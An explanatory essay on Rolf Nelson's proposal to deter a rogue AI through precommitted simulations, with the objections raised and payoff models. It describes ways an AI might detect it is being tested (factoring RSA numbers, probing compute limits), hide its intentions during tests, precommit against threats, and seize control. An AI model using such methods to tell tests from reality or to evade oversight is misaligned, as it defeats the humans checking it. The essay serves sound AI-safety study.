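# Objections to Rolf Nelson's "AI deterrence" proposal, and his replies

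## What did Nelson propose, and where was it criticised?

AI deterrence is a proposed way to influence an artificial intelligence that threatens humanity and that nobody can stop. Rolf Nelson described it in August 2007 on SL4, an email list about superhuman AI and its dangers. He suggested that people make a public promise long before any such AI exists. They would promise that if a benevolent AI arrives instead, they will ask it to create a copy of the dangerous AI that might have come about. The copy will live in a simulated world, and they will reward or punish it according to how it treats the people there. A real dangerous AI would know of the promise and could not rule out that it was the copy, so it might spare humanity.

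In discussions of the proposal, a Friendly AI is a powerful AI that acts in humanity's interest and would run the promised simulations. An Unfriendly AI, which Nelson also calls a rogue AI or RAI, is a powerful AI whose goals give no weight to human survival. It could harm people because they are in its way, without hating them. Game theorists would call the promise a precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action one may have no reason to take when the time comes.

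Nelson drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that, under certain assumptions, we may be living in a computer simulation. In a short 2007 blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson noted that Elga, also a philosopher, had published a similar scheme in 2004 with a human villain in place of the AI.

### The message to SL4

Nelson asked his readers to pretend that only two futures are possible. In one, somebody invents a strong Friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, somebody accidentally unleashes an Unfriendly AI in 2040 whose only goal is to "perform calculation C out to 400 decimal places". This AI has absorbed the Internet and invented self-replicating nanobots. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computronium (matter arranged for computing) to calculate C, which will kill the human race as a side effect.

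He then closed off the obvious answers. Nothing that anyone does before 2040 can make the good future more likely or the bad one less likely, so better engineering is no help. What can a person in 2007 still do to keep that AI from destroying mankind? Nelson called this the AI Deterrence problem, and offered a first answer as a proof of concept:

1. In 2007 you make the promise loudly, publicly and credibly.
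2. If the Friendly AI arrives, you wait until things settle down, say until 2050, and ask it to create a copy of the Unfriendly AI from the other future.
3. The Friendly AI gives the copy the beliefs, goals, inputs and observations that the original would have had, so that the copy has no reliable way of knowing that it is not the original.
4. You run the copy up to the point where it believes that it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind.
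5. If the copy goes ahead, you pull the plug and it never calculates C. If it repents, rewrites its own code to become Friendly and calculates C in some harmless way, you let it finish.

Steps 2 to 5 make up a deterrence simulation. The copy is punished, without pain, by losing the one thing it wants, which is the only loss that matters to an AI with a single goal.

The threat cannot be carried out against the original AI. In the bad future there is no Friendly AI, and soon there will be no people either, so nobody will shut the original down. The threat can be carried out only against the copy, whose good behaviour saves no one in the real world. But the AI has the same program and the same evidence in both cases, so it will decide the same way in both. It cannot follow the rule "spare humanity if I am the copy, otherwise take over", because it cannot tell whether it is the copy. It has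 to choose one action for both cases, weighing the results in 2040 against those in 2050.

This is also why the promise has to be early and public. The AI of 2040 has read the promise on the Internet, and so has the copy, which receives the same inputs. Because Nelson makes the promise before the two futures diverge, it is part of the history of both.

Nelson claimed only that the AI may be deterred, and he added that the result probably depends on its implicit beliefs about probability. In a non-technical introduction posted on his blog on 5 November 2007, he conceded that "neither you nor I would ever accept this line of reasoning", but he wanted to ask whether a rogue AI might accept it under some circumstances.

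His second proposal, which he thought more powerful, leaves the details to the Friendly AI. He reasoned that both AIs are smarter than we are, so they can work out the details themselves. In 2007 you promise that in 2050 you will ask the Friendly AI to consider every concrete promise you could have made in 2007 and tell you which would have been most effective at enticing the Unfriendly AI to become Friendly. You will then act as if you had made that promise. Nelson saw some danger that the Friendly AI would secretly refuse to cooperate, and said he would do what he could to reduce that risk. He later worked this second-order promise into a more careful pledge, the Open Promise.

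An objection to the particular terms of the first promise, such as the switching-off or the demand that the AI rewrite its code, may be sound but not apply to the second proposal, because there the Friendly AI can choose better terms. An objection defeats both proposals only if it applies to every promise of this type.

### The coin model and the break-even probability

The SL4 message contains no numbers, but Nelson gave some two months later in *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), a blog post of 21 October that he described as the beginning of an attempt to analyse one particular AI. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. It considers the programs that could have produced its observations, gives the shorter ones more weight, and acts to maximise its expected reward. AIXI-tl is a version that limits computing time and program length, and Nelson narrowed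 it further by restricting the reward in each cycle to 0 or 1.

In the model, the inhabitants of a simple world want a Friendly AI, and Alice and Bob each offer to build one. One is a super-genius who will succeed, and the other is an ordinary genius who will build AIXI by mistake. Nobody can find out which is which until it is too late. Suppose Alice is the super-genius. She announces in advance that, if she gets the job, her Friendly AI will build an AIXI, feed it exactly the observations it would have had if Bob had got the job, and shut it off unless it spares the inhabitants. Then Alice and Bob toss a coin, and the winner builds the AI. Whoever wins, an AIXI will exist and receive the same inputs.

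Left to itself, the AIXI would trick the inhabitants into building an army of robots to hold down its reward button, and would then jail or kill them to stop them dismantling the robots. Nelson set the value of this outcome to the AIXI at 1. In the alternative, which he called "Grudgingly Friendly" and valued at 0.999, the AIXI still seizes control and builds the robots, but it leaves the inhabitants reasonable autonomy wherever it can do so without substantial risk to itself. Demanding this behavior is milder than the demand in the SL4 message, where the AI had to rewrite itself to become Friendly.

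| What the AI does | Payoff if it is the original (Bob won) | Payoff if it is the copy (Alice won) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over | 1 | 0 |
| Spares the inhabitants | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The simulation probability, p, is the probability that the AI assigns to being the simulated copy. Taking over is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0, which is 1 − p. Sparing the inhabitants is worth 0.999 whether or not the AI is simulated. Sparing them is therefore the better choice when 0.999 > 1 − p, that is, when p > 0.001. This threshold is the break-even probability, and it is low enough that sparing them can be the better choice even if the AI thinks it is probably not simulated.

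Nelson stated the same condition in bits, because AIXI bases probability on program length. Each extra bit in an explanation halves its weight. Suppose the shortest explanation in which the AI is the copy is k bits longer than the shortest in which it is the original. The odds that it is the copy are then 1 to 2^k. The break-even odds are 1 to 999, or roughly 1 to 2^10, so deterrence works in the model as long as k is less than about 10.

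The two explanations describe the same world up to the coin toss, and heads takes no more bits to specify than tails. They differ mainly in how they pick out the AI whose inputs must be predicted. In Nelson's example, one might pick out the first powerful AI ever to exist and the other the second. Specifying "second" plausibly takes only a few more bits than specifying "first", but Nelson did not calculate the difference.

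He also stipulated the 0.999 rather than deriving it. The result depends on this number because the break-even probability is the share of its payoff that the AI gives up by sparing people. If sparing them meant giving up a tenth of its payoff, the simulation probability would have to exceed 0.1, and the copy's explanation could be only about 3 bits longer.

Other conditions are specific to AIXI. Alice's Friendly AI must be transparent, in the sense that the AIXI can predict what it will do. This version of AIXI assigns zero reward forever to any scenario it cannot compute, so it would treat an opaque "Alice won" scenario as worthless and act as if Bob had won. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, it would instead seek out scenarios it could not compute. Nelson concluded that the transparency requirement does not apply to all Unfriendly AIs. He also assumed that odd laws of physics make every copy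 of the AI indestructible, and he acknowledged that many of his postulates were unrealistic. The model shows that the reasoning is consistent for one idealised agent, but it does not show how a real system would reason.

*AIXI, draft 0.21* also contains a fallback for an AI that never considers that it might be in a simulation. Deterrence is useless against such an AI, but people can test it by putting it and a Friendly AI in a simulated environment and seeing which of them misbehaves. An AI that takes the possibility of simulation seriously may hide its intentions during the test, but the promise may deter it. Nelson acknowledged that for AIs between these two extremes, both methods might work, or neither.

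In *Things that could go wrong*, a blog post of 9 December 2007, Nelson called deterrence a possible last line of defence and wrote that "we'd have to be pretty lucky to pull it off". He never presented it as a main line of defence. He judged its chance of success small but not negligible, and thought it worth pursuing given the stakes.

### What survives of the discussion

People argued about the proposal on forums and in blog comments, but the record is patchy. Nelson's blog points to two threads on SL4. His own message survives because LessWrong users later copied it, but searches of the SL4 archive and a mirror did not find the replies. A search for an exchange on Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, also found nothing. A later LessWrong commenter thought that the original version fell "a few steps short of making sense" and credited norman noman, a participant in the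 SL4 debate, among others, with repairing it. The repaired version replaces the one-way threat with cooperation between rogue and Friendly AIs that simulate one another.

The blog itself is better preserved. In *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson listed six ways deterrence could fail and asked for more. The post has four comments. Michael Vassar suggested five more possibilities. Nelson replied that these were good points and asked what Vassar meant by one of them, then added a second comment passing on an objection about computing resources that gwern0 had emailed him. The fourth comment is anonymous and has little to do with the proposal. Five years later, on 8 December 2012, Nelson published an updated list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*.

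In a May 2010 open thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum that took up many of SL4's subjects, a commenter argued that the AI would alter itself to avoid understanding the threat, and got at least one reply. A later LessWrong post reproduced Nelson's message and drew the longest surviving exchange. In it, the same commenter mentions having raised the point "back in May", which dates the post to later in 2010. At least one more LessWrong discussion quotes the message. One participant recalls carmakers cheating on emissions tests a few years earlier, so that discussion almost certainly dates from the second half of the 2010s or later.

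The objections are arguments, often a paragraph long, and several of their writers say they are unsure of them. None of these discussions reports an experiment. The objections are easiest to judge against three conditions that must hold for the promise to save anyone. First, the AI of 2040 must assign more than the break-even probability to being the copy. Second, what happens to the copy must matter enough, by the AI's own goal, to change its choice. Third, someone would have to keep the promise in 2050, because otherwise the AI has no reason to hold back in 2040.

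## Would the AI believe that it might be in a simulation?

Given the payoffs in Nelson's coin model, the AI will ignore the promise only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it is the original, or if it never considers whether it might be in a simulation.

### Testing the world for limits

As Nelson summarised gwern0's objection in the comments on *Things that could go wrong*, people might not credibly have the resources to simulate a given AI. The AI might deliberately use more and more computing power to see whether it reaches the limits of a computer simulating its world. Nelson conceded that this could defeat deterrence if people could neither discourage the AI from testing this nor fake the result.

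Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later argued that faking reality would be hard, while criticising a related plan in which developers try to keep an AI unsure whether its training has ended. He said reality is the first place the AI reaches that has far more computing power than the AI itself, and the AI can confirm this with experiments, for example in fluid dynamics. A simulator without enough computing power might skip the experiments and give the AI false memories of their success. But a suspicious AI could factor a huge number of the kind used in RSA encryption, which takes enormous computation, and then use the prime factors throughout its later thoughts and actions. If the factors were false, errors would appear throughout those thoughts and actions, and the simulator would have to find and fix each one.

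Soares did not think such deception impossible in principle, but he thought that anyone who understood the AI's mind well enough to manage it could use that knowledge to build a Friendly AI instead. This is a strong argument against developers who hope to fool an AI smarter than themselves, but not against Nelson, whose simulations start only after a Friendly AI exists to run them. The point about computing power does apply to Nelson's proposal. The Friendly AI must either supply the correct factors or tamper with the copy's mind, and a copy with an altered mind may no longer make the decisions the original would.

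In the 2010 LessWrong thread, one commenter suggested that the simulation could be coarser than reality, because a copy that has never been outside it would not know how much detail to expect. The commenter also suggested that a global rule could delete any realisation that the world is simulated. Another commenter answered that such a rule would need detailed knowledge of how the AI thinks, especially if the AI rebuilds its own memory. Coarseness conflicts with Nelson's design, in which the original and the copy receive the same inputs. If the original sees finer detail than any simulation could show, it can conclude that it is the original.

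But the AI's test would have to be very reliable. Suppose the AI starts with even odds of being in a simulation, the original always passes the test, and one simulation in a hundred also passes. An AI that passes should put the odds that it is simulated at 1 to 100, which is still above the break-even odds of 1 to 999. The test removes the threat only if fewer than one simulation in 999 passes it.

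The other remedy is to discourage the AI from testing whether its world is real. David Matolcsi revived the proposal on LessWrong in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), and credited Nelson with the earliest version he knew of. In his version, future humans simulate whole societies on the verge of building advanced AI. An AI that takes over in one of them can earn a reward, which Matolcsi set at ten real planets. To earn it, the AI must rewrite its code so that it will never harm the humans, before it is smart enough to tell whether its world is real. If it starts testing first, it loses the reward. An AI that complies may later become confident that its world is real, but by then the commitment is part of its code. If computer simulations proved unconvincing, Matolcsi would use physical planets on which life evolves and builds AI while tiny robots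 watch.

In the coin model, this rule makes testing exactly as risky as taking over. An AI that tests takes over and gets 1 if it finds that it is the original, and gets 0 if it is the copy. Testing is therefore worth 1 − p, the same as an immediate takeover. But this holds only if the simulators notice the test. If they miss it, the AI can take over if the world is real and behave well if it is simulated, which is better for it than any other plan.

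### Refusing to take the idea seriously

An AI might also decide that the possibility of being in a simulation isn't worth considering. In the LessWrong discussion that mentions emissions tests, one participant claimed to be "as sure as I need to be" of not living in a simulation, meaning that they ignored the possibility in every decision. They argued that the more a person knows about the world, the less likely it becomes that an all-powerful genie is faking it all. They compared believers in the genie to somebody who claims to have a dragon in the garage and has an excuse for every failed test. They added that a three-line computer program could replace these believers by answering every input with the message that the genie did it. They argued that a rogue AI would be smart enough to see this too, but allowed that a greater intelligence might find a better argument for a different conclusion.

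The participant then recalled that several carmakers had made engine software that recognised an emissions test and limited emissions only during the test. The participant thought that software that learned for itself to do well both in tests and on the road would have found the same trick without any intent to cheat. This comparison fits gwern0's objection better than it fits the dismissal, because the trick relies on differences between a test and ordinary driving that the software can detect, and an AI that looks for such differences is taking the possibility of a simulation seriously.

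The complaint about the genie is fair against a hypothesis that could explain any observation. Nelson's promise is more specific, since he says who will run the simulation, when, and why. Elga's version of the scheme, which has a human villain, helps show how much this specificity matters.

In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

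Elga argued for the equal split with a thought experiment about a man named Al. Researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and duplicate Al in his sleep however it lands. When Al wakes, he should give heads a probability of 10%, and learning that he is Al should not change this, because the duplication happens either way. Suppose he learns instead that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga held that heads should still have a probability of 10%. He defended this by imagining that the researchers let only one of the two wake: Al after heads, or the duplicate after tails. Al knew in advance that somebody would wake with these memories whatever happened, so waking gives him no evidence about the coin. If a and d are the probabilities he gave to being Al and being the duplicate before he learned that only two possibilities remained,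 the probability of heads afterwards is 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9d), which equals 10% only if a = d.

Other philosophers disputed this. In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objected that such principles normally confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical situations. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) called the reasoning circular, because one of the thought experiments relies on a claim that is justified only if one already accepts the equal split.

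Even if Elga was right, his principle does not cover Nelson's case. He restricted it to duplicates who exist in the same possible world, and he thought it absurd to give equal weight to being a brain in a vat in some other possible world. In Nelson's case, the original AI exists only in the bad future and the simulated copy only in the good one, so the AI cannot use Elga's rule to reach a 50% probability that it is in a simulation. It has to judge how likely the good future was, and Elga accepted a default bias against hypotheses on which one's senses are broadly misleading.

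The dismissal succeeds only if that bias is strong enough. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it highly improbable that he is in a simulation, for two reasons. He considers simulation scenarios less probable from the outset, and he considers his evidence more likely outside a simulation than inside one. But if the odds of a simulation start at 1 to 20 and the evidence lowers them by another factor of 20, they are still 1 to 400, and an AI with Nelson's payoffs should still spare humanity. Schwarz's second reason is also weaker against a deterrence simulation, which is meant to reproduce the original AI's evidence exactly.

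Nelson had doubts of his own. In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, he guessed that Elga, if asked whether he would really surrender in Dr. Evil's place, would honestly answer "No", and admitted that the guess was unfalsifiable. Five years later, in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, he wrote that humans never change their actions because of simulation arguments, and that the reasons might hold for many other powerful intelligences, perhaps all. This is a serious concession, but human behaviour is weak evidence about the AI. People who wonder whether they live in a simulation usually have nothing to act on because they don't know what the simulators would reward, whereas the AI of 2040 would know from having read the terms.

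### AIs that never ask the question

Some AIs would never weigh the odds that they are in a simulation. Nelson's 2007 list includes an AI that destroys the world before it considers whether the world is real. He later added that this might still be a partial win, if the AI changed its mind and recreated a world for humans. Another AI might reject the idea because of faulty logic. The makers of a third might believe that their own world is real and program this belief into the AI as an axiom. The same axiom might evolve if acting as though the world is real were useful enough.

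Nelson wrote in his 2012 list that AIXI-tl cannot act constructively in scenarios where it is aware of computers as powerful as itself. Its limits on program length and computing time keep it from modelling a computer that exceeds them. Most futures with a Friendly AI would contain such computers, so AIXI-tl has trouble modelling many of the simulations meant to deter it. *AIXI, draft 0.21* avoided the problem by assuming that both the Friendly AI and the machine simulating the environment stay within the limits. This assumption is a strange restriction on a Friendly AI powerful enough to run the scheme.

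Nelson argued that an AI that acts too soon, reasons badly or holds the axiom is irrational by the standard of its own goals, because AIs in its situation, originals and copies together, would do better on average if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. In the coin model, suppose that 100 of 1,000 AIs are copies. If they all ignore the possibility, the 900 originals get 1 each and the copies get nothing, for an average of 0.9. If they all spare the inhabitants, the average is 0.999. But if only one AI in 10,000 is a copy, the average is 0.9999 if they ignore the possibility and still 0.999 if they spare the inhabitants. Nelson's claim is therefore true only when copies make up more than a thousandth of the total. It also requires the Friendly AI to simulate AIs that cannot respond to the promise. Otherwise, every AI with the axiom is an original and loses nothing by holding it.

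Even where Nelson is right that it is irrational for an AI to be certain its world is real, that irrationality does not protect people. Even if it could rewrite its own code, such an AI would see no reason to remove an axiom that works against its goals, because it would judge the change by its present beliefs. People would then have to rely on Nelson's fallback, the test in a simulated environment.

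### Was a Friendly AI ever likely, and would it copy this AI?

An AI that does consider the question has to estimate how likely humanity was to build a Friendly AI, since nobody else would run the promised simulations. The odds in the coin toss are even by assumption. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares warned against using a person's own uncertainty as the estimate. Someone who does not know how hard the problem is might give humanity a 20% chance, even though its difficulty already determines the result in nearly every branch of history. If survival required 75 quantum events to go the right way, each at even odds, the chance would be 2^−75, or about 1 in 4 × 10^22. Matolcsi did not believe the chance was so small, and he saw no reason to count only the branches that split off from the present and not those of the last 200 years. Still, the AI of 2040 may know far more than people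 do about how hard the problem was, and the promise will not influence it if it concludes that humanity never had a chance.

The Friendly AI would also have to simulate the right rogue AI. A commenter in the 2010 thread said that nobody can promise to simulate every possible one, because a rogue AI might want to calculate large Mersenne primes, the digits of pi or some constant that interests a single mathematician. Another answered that simulating a random sample of the AIs that might have arisen would be enough. The first commenter replied that, with so many possible goals, any particular AI should still think it unlikely that it is in a simulation.

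This reply leaves out the fact that a rare AI is rare in both futures. Suppose one rogue AI in a million wants the digits of pi. The bad future then has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such an AI, and so does a single random draw in the good future. If the two futures are equally likely, an AI that wants the digits of pi is as likely to be the copy as the original. The objection succeeds only if the Friendly AI's sampling underestimates the frequency of such AIs by a factor of about a thousand.

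### Rival simulations

In a comment on the 2007 list, Michael Vassar suggested that the AI might recognise, for reasons unknown to people, that it is more likely to be in another type of simulation than in one where friendly behaviour is rewarded. Nelson's 2012 list includes the possibility that other simulation arguments "completely overwhelm" his own and make the AI hard to predict or influence.

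A rival simulation defeats Nelson's promise only if its simulators reward takeover or punish restraint. Suppose the AI thinks it 90% likely that it is in a historian's simulation where its conduct doesn't affect its payoff, 9.9% likely that it is the original and 0.1% likely that it is Nelson's copy. Taking over gains it 0.001 if it is the original and loses it 0.999 if it is Nelson's copy. Weighted by probability, the gain is 0.000099 and the loss is 0.000999, so sparing humanity is still much better. The historian's simulation doesn't change either figure. A rival that does reward takeover or punish restraint, with stakes equal to Nelson's, would cancel his promise if it were about as likely as his simulation.

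Matolcsi expected most simulators to have the opposite preference. He thought a civilisation friendly to humans has at least as much reason as an unfriendly AI to simulate Earth on the brink of advanced AI. Soares saw no reason to expect simulators to give an AI extra resources for being nice to humans. Both views are guesses about the motives of unknown beings. Matolcsi hoped to give the AI some evidence by publishing his plan where it could read it.

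Lucius Bushnaq argued in a comment on Matolcsi's post that a rogue AI that has taken over could run simulations of its own, and would have a clear motive to do so. Its younger self, facing the choice, would then expect to be in one of those simulations instead of a human one. Suppose humans had a 1% chance of winning and would run 1,000 simulations if they did. To keep the younger AI's probability of being in a human simulation down to 0.1%, the victorious AI would need to run about 1,000 × 0.01 / 0.001 simulations, or 10,000. Since the AI wins 99 times out of 100, Bushnaq thought it could easily devote more resources to simulations than the humans could.

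Matolcsi answered that the AI would need relatively few resources to run the simulations, but it would also have to reward the simulated AIs and offer more than the humans, some of whom would give up far more than one planet to save Earth. An AI that values every planet equally would not make that trade. Soares thought the number of simulations was irrelevant to the argument.

### Copies the AI makes of itself

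Nelson's 2007 list also includes an AI that creates many simulated copies of itself. He had in mind an AI that uses something like evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If such an AI takes over and then makes many copies that have the same evidence it has now, most AIs in its position will live in a world where the takeover succeeded. Its decision to take over is then evidence that it lives in that world too.

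Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, the Friendly AI runs one deterrence simulation. In the other, the rogue AI wins and makes N copies of itself, each of which gets the full reward for taking over. If the rogue AI gives every instance of itself equal weight, its probability of being in the deterrence simulation is 1/(N + 2).

| Copies made by the rogue AI | Simulation probability if a Friendly AI had a 50% chance | Simulation probability if a Friendly AI had a 10% chance |
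|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.000998 | 0.00011 |

At even odds, 999 copies bring the probability below the break-even level of 0.001. If the Friendly AI had only a 10% chance, 111 copies would be enough.

Nelson had worked on a similar case on 2 October 2007, nineteen days before *AIXI, draft 0.21*. He imagined an AIXI that cannot give itself a reward above 0.5 per cycle but can build a "Happy AIXI", which relives the original's experiences and then receives 1. The AIXI doesn't know which of the two it is, so it has a reason to start the project. But it foresees that halfway through it will realise it is not the happy one and lose interest, so it never begins. It needs a copy that can survive after it loses interest, perhaps in a sealed pod deep underground or in the care of a new AI that insists on maintaining the copy.

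Nelson later marked this draft as deprecated because he had realized that AIXI does not work this way. An agent that weights explanations by their length need not give every copy equal weight. Specifying one copy among a thousand can take about ten extra bits, which cuts that copy's weight by a factor of about a thousand, so all the copies together may weigh little more than a single copy would alone.

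If the AI does count copies equally, the Friendly AI can respond by running more simulations. Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his own conclusion because the fate of the Earth might then depend on this kind of "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as himself and each facing torture if it surrendered. The Philosophy Defense Force could then have made thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil could have responded with millions.

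Nelson's payoffs put the rogue AI at a disadvantage in this race. At even odds, it must outnumber the Friendly AI's simulations by about 999 to 1, so it needs nearly a million copies to counter 1,000 simulations. Those copies use resources that it wants for its own goal. If they reduce its payoff by more than the thousandth it would give up by sparing humanity, they are not worth making.

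## Would the threat change what the AI chooses?

An AI may think it is quite likely a simulated copy and still take over, because it doesn't care about anything the simulators can do to the copy.

### Goals that a simulation cannot satisfy

In the 2010 LessWrong thread, a commenter objected that many Unfriendly AIs want things they could never get inside a simulation. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might not count simulated paperclips as paperclips. In that case, taking over is never the worse choice, because destroying humanity gets it more paperclips if its world is real, and nothing it does will change the number if its world is simulated.

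In the coin model, both payoffs in the copy's column would be 0 for this AI, so there would be no break-even probability. Even if it were 99.9% sure of being the copy, it would lose nothing by taking over and would gain a little if it turned out to be the original.

The commenter who had proposed simulating a random sample of AIs conceded the point, and added that the AI must also be satiable, meaning that a finite amount of something is enough for it. This is a separate condition, since an AI might want only a million paperclips but not count simulated ones. Another might want as many digits of pi as possible, which a computer inside a simulation can calculate as well as any other.

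Nelson's calculation C meets both conditions, since it stops at 400 decimal places and gives the same result wherever a computer runs it. This mattered in an exchange with a participant who said they would answer any such threat with "Bring on the torture!" They reasoned that nobody could hurt them if they were the original, and that as the copy they would accept some pain to help the original win, because everything inside the simulation depends on the world that runs it. They expected their copies to agree.

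Another participant replied that a copy and an original could agree to care only about the original, but that Nelson's AI has no reason to. It wants C completed, and a copy that completes C has completed it on real hardware. Shutting the copy down prevents something both of them want. The copy's world also contains no original for it to help.

The first participant accepted this for "that particular contrived example" but doubted that real goals would be so convenient. Computation is a physical process that uses energy, and "computing C" might ultimately mean storing the result in a particular physical medium. An AI with that goal might reject a simulated medium, much as the paperclip maximiser rejects simulated paperclips. Nelson's 2007 list, in *Things that could go wrong*, includes an AI whose highest goals refer explicitly to things "outside any simulation".

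The simulators can still reward such an AI in the real world. If the copy spares its simulated humans, the Friendly AI could make real paperclips for it. Matolcsi offered real planets partly for this reason. The paperclip objection therefore works against a reward that exists only inside the simulation, but Nelson's second proposal would let the Friendly AI choose a different reward. For this to work, the AI would have to believe that its conduct could lead to more paperclips in a world it cannot see.

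Some AIs might give simulated results some weight, but less than real ones. A participant in the 2010 thread illustrated this with an agent that has a 50% chance of being simulated. Complying costs it 10 units if it is real and gains it 10 if it is simulated. Refusing gains it 50 if it is real and costs it 100 if it is simulated. If the agent weights both cases equally, complying is worth 0 on average and refusing is worth −25, so it should comply. If it multiplies simulated payoffs by 0.001, complying is worth about −5 and refusing about 25, so it should refuse. The participant chose 0.001 arbitrarily, but the agent should refuse at any factor below about 0.55.

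Nelson's payoffs allow for a much steeper discount. At even odds, his AI should spare people as long as it values the copy's payoff at slightly more than a thousandth of the full amount. Another LessWrong commenter suggested that an AI might discount simulated paperclips because it values objects more when a shorter description is enough to locate them, and paperclips in the real world would have shorter descriptions than paperclips in a simulation within it. If each extra bit halved a paperclip's value, as it halves an explanation's weight in AIXI, the AI would still comply at even odds if the simulated paperclips needed fewer than about 10 extra bits.

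### A trade between possible worlds

The participant who would have refused the threat suggested replacing it with a trade. The AI in the bad future would spare the people there and accept a slightly worse result. In return, the people in the good future would run its computation for it. The participant imagined the two futures as quantum branches that had split many years earlier.

The AI could accept this trade even if it correctly concluded that its world was real and it was the original. But the participant said the trade must also be credible, and the AI must regard events in a distant branch as "real enough to trade for". They thought this required such a specific goal that it was "the corner case of a corner case".

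Another LessWrong commenter, responding to a later rediscovery of the idea, considered the trade essential but not the simulation. This commenter saw the trade as one between aligned and unaligned superintelligences, rather than between an AI and humans, over how to divide resources between branches. Simulation may still be useful, because the Friendly AI has to find out whether the rogue AI would have kept its side of the bargain, and it could do so by running a copy.

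The trade would not work on some AIs that the original promise might influence. AIXI maximizes only its own reward, so it gains nothing when another AI is rewarded in another branch. It responds to Nelson's promise only because it might be the copy. An AI that wants C computed in as many branches as possible has a reason to accept the trade even when it knows it is the original.

### How large must the reward be?

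In the coin model, a copy that behaves well receives 0.999, almost the full payoff. This is plausible for AIXI, because whoever controls its inputs controls its reward. It is also plausible for an AI that wants C to 400 decimal places, because people can satisfy it with one calculation. It is much less plausible for an AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get.

Suppose the original loses a share c of its payoff by sparing people, and the copy receives a reward r, measured on the same scale, for sparing them. If p is again the simulation probability, sparing people is the better choice when p × r > (1 − p) × c. At even odds, the reward need only exceed the loss.

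Michael Vassar raised the problem of small rewards in his comment on Nelson's 2007 list. He suggested that the AI might measure its success as a fraction of the "possible payoff", so that a small share of all available resources would be worth little to it. Nelson replied that he was not sure what "possible payoff" meant, and Vassar did not answer there. If it means the most that the AI could have obtained in any future, a gift of ten planets is a negligible fraction of it. If it means the most that the copy can obtain from its simulators, ten planets could be all of it, and r would be close to 1. Vassar's mention of all available resources suggests that he meant the larger total.

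By 2012, Nelson had listed a similar case himself. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* considers an AI whose utility is linear in the percentage of the cosmos's resources that it directly controls, so twice the resources are always twice as good. If even a tiny change in its behaviour carries a significant minimum loss or risk, people may be unable to offer enough to make up for it. Nelson concluded that in this case "we will be unable to cooperate at all."

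His own limit on spending shows how easily this could happen. The Open Promise, his later pledge, covers only promises that people could keep with about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. If they give that whole share to one copy, and they control as much of the cosmos as the rogue AI would have, the reward r is 0.00001, and the AI's decision depends on what it loses by sparing people.

Turchin (2021) estimated that loss in *Message to Any Future AI*, an article meant for future AIs to read. He calculated that the atoms in human bodies are worth less than one part in ten billion to an AI. He also asked for more than survival, proposing that the AI spend a millionth of its resources on acting like a benevolent AI. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, he wrote, this would equal the energy of 100,000 stars.

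| Share of its payoff that the original loses by sparing people | Simulation probability needed if the reward is 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| One part in ten billion | 0.00001 |
| One part in a million | 0.09 |
| One part in a hundred thousand | 0.5 |
| One part in a thousand, as in the coin model | 0.99 |

If the AI gave up only the use of people's atoms by sparing them, even a very small probability of being in a simulation would be enough to make it do so. But Nelson also worried about the risk of leaving people alive. They might, for example, build a second AI that competes with the first, and that risk could matter far more to the first AI than their atoms. Turchin argued that an AI that spares people can still kill them later, whereas it cannot undo their extinction. This favours waiting, but it is little help to an AI that has accepted Nelson's original terms, because once it rewrites itself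 to become Friendly, it can no longer choose to kill them.

A commenter in the 2010 thread reached a similar conclusion without numbers. They thought the threat could give people "not much" control over reality, "but some". In their view, the amount depended on how much the AI valued what happened in simulations, and the threat's low probability reduced it further.

Vassar also suggested that the AI might see a small chance of an infinite payoff that is available only if its world is real. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so no finite reward to the copy could outweigh it, and the AI would act as if it were the original. If the infinite payoff instead depended on being in some other, less likely simulation, the AI would do whatever it thought that simulation's creators wanted.

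Nelson did not answer this suggestion separately. His coin model excludes infinite payoffs, because the reward in each cycle is limited and the AI plans over a fixed number of cycles. Without such limits, an AI that cares first about an infinite payoff will take over if sparing people reduces its chance of that payoff even slightly. Otherwise, it can spare them and still pursue the payoff.

An AI could guard against infinite payoffs by ignoring all very small probabilities, but it might then ignore Nelson's promise too. Turchin considered an AI that protects itself from blackmail by refusing every deal with a small probability and a high payoff. He answered that the probability of being in a simulation is not small, and that an AI that accepts Bostrom's reasoning might put it above 50% or even above 99%. That probability covers simulations of every kind, but Nelson's promise depends on the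 probability of a simulation that rewards sparing humanity. If an AI put this second probability at 0.5% and ignored everything below 1%, it would disregard the promise, even though 0.5% is five times the break-even probability in the coin model.

### Could the AI commit itself first?

In the May 2010 open thread, a LessWrong commenter argued that the AI could make its own precommitment. Before it first looked at the outside world, it would have an incentive to alter itself so that it could not understand threats of this type. People who later simulated it would find that it had already done so, making their threats pointless. The AI would have gained the advantage of moving first, even though people had published their promise decades earlier. The commenter attributed this incentive to "Schellingian reasons", after Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on threats and commitment.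 Later that year, the commenter said that the argument still sounded neat but that they had "no idea if it's correct".

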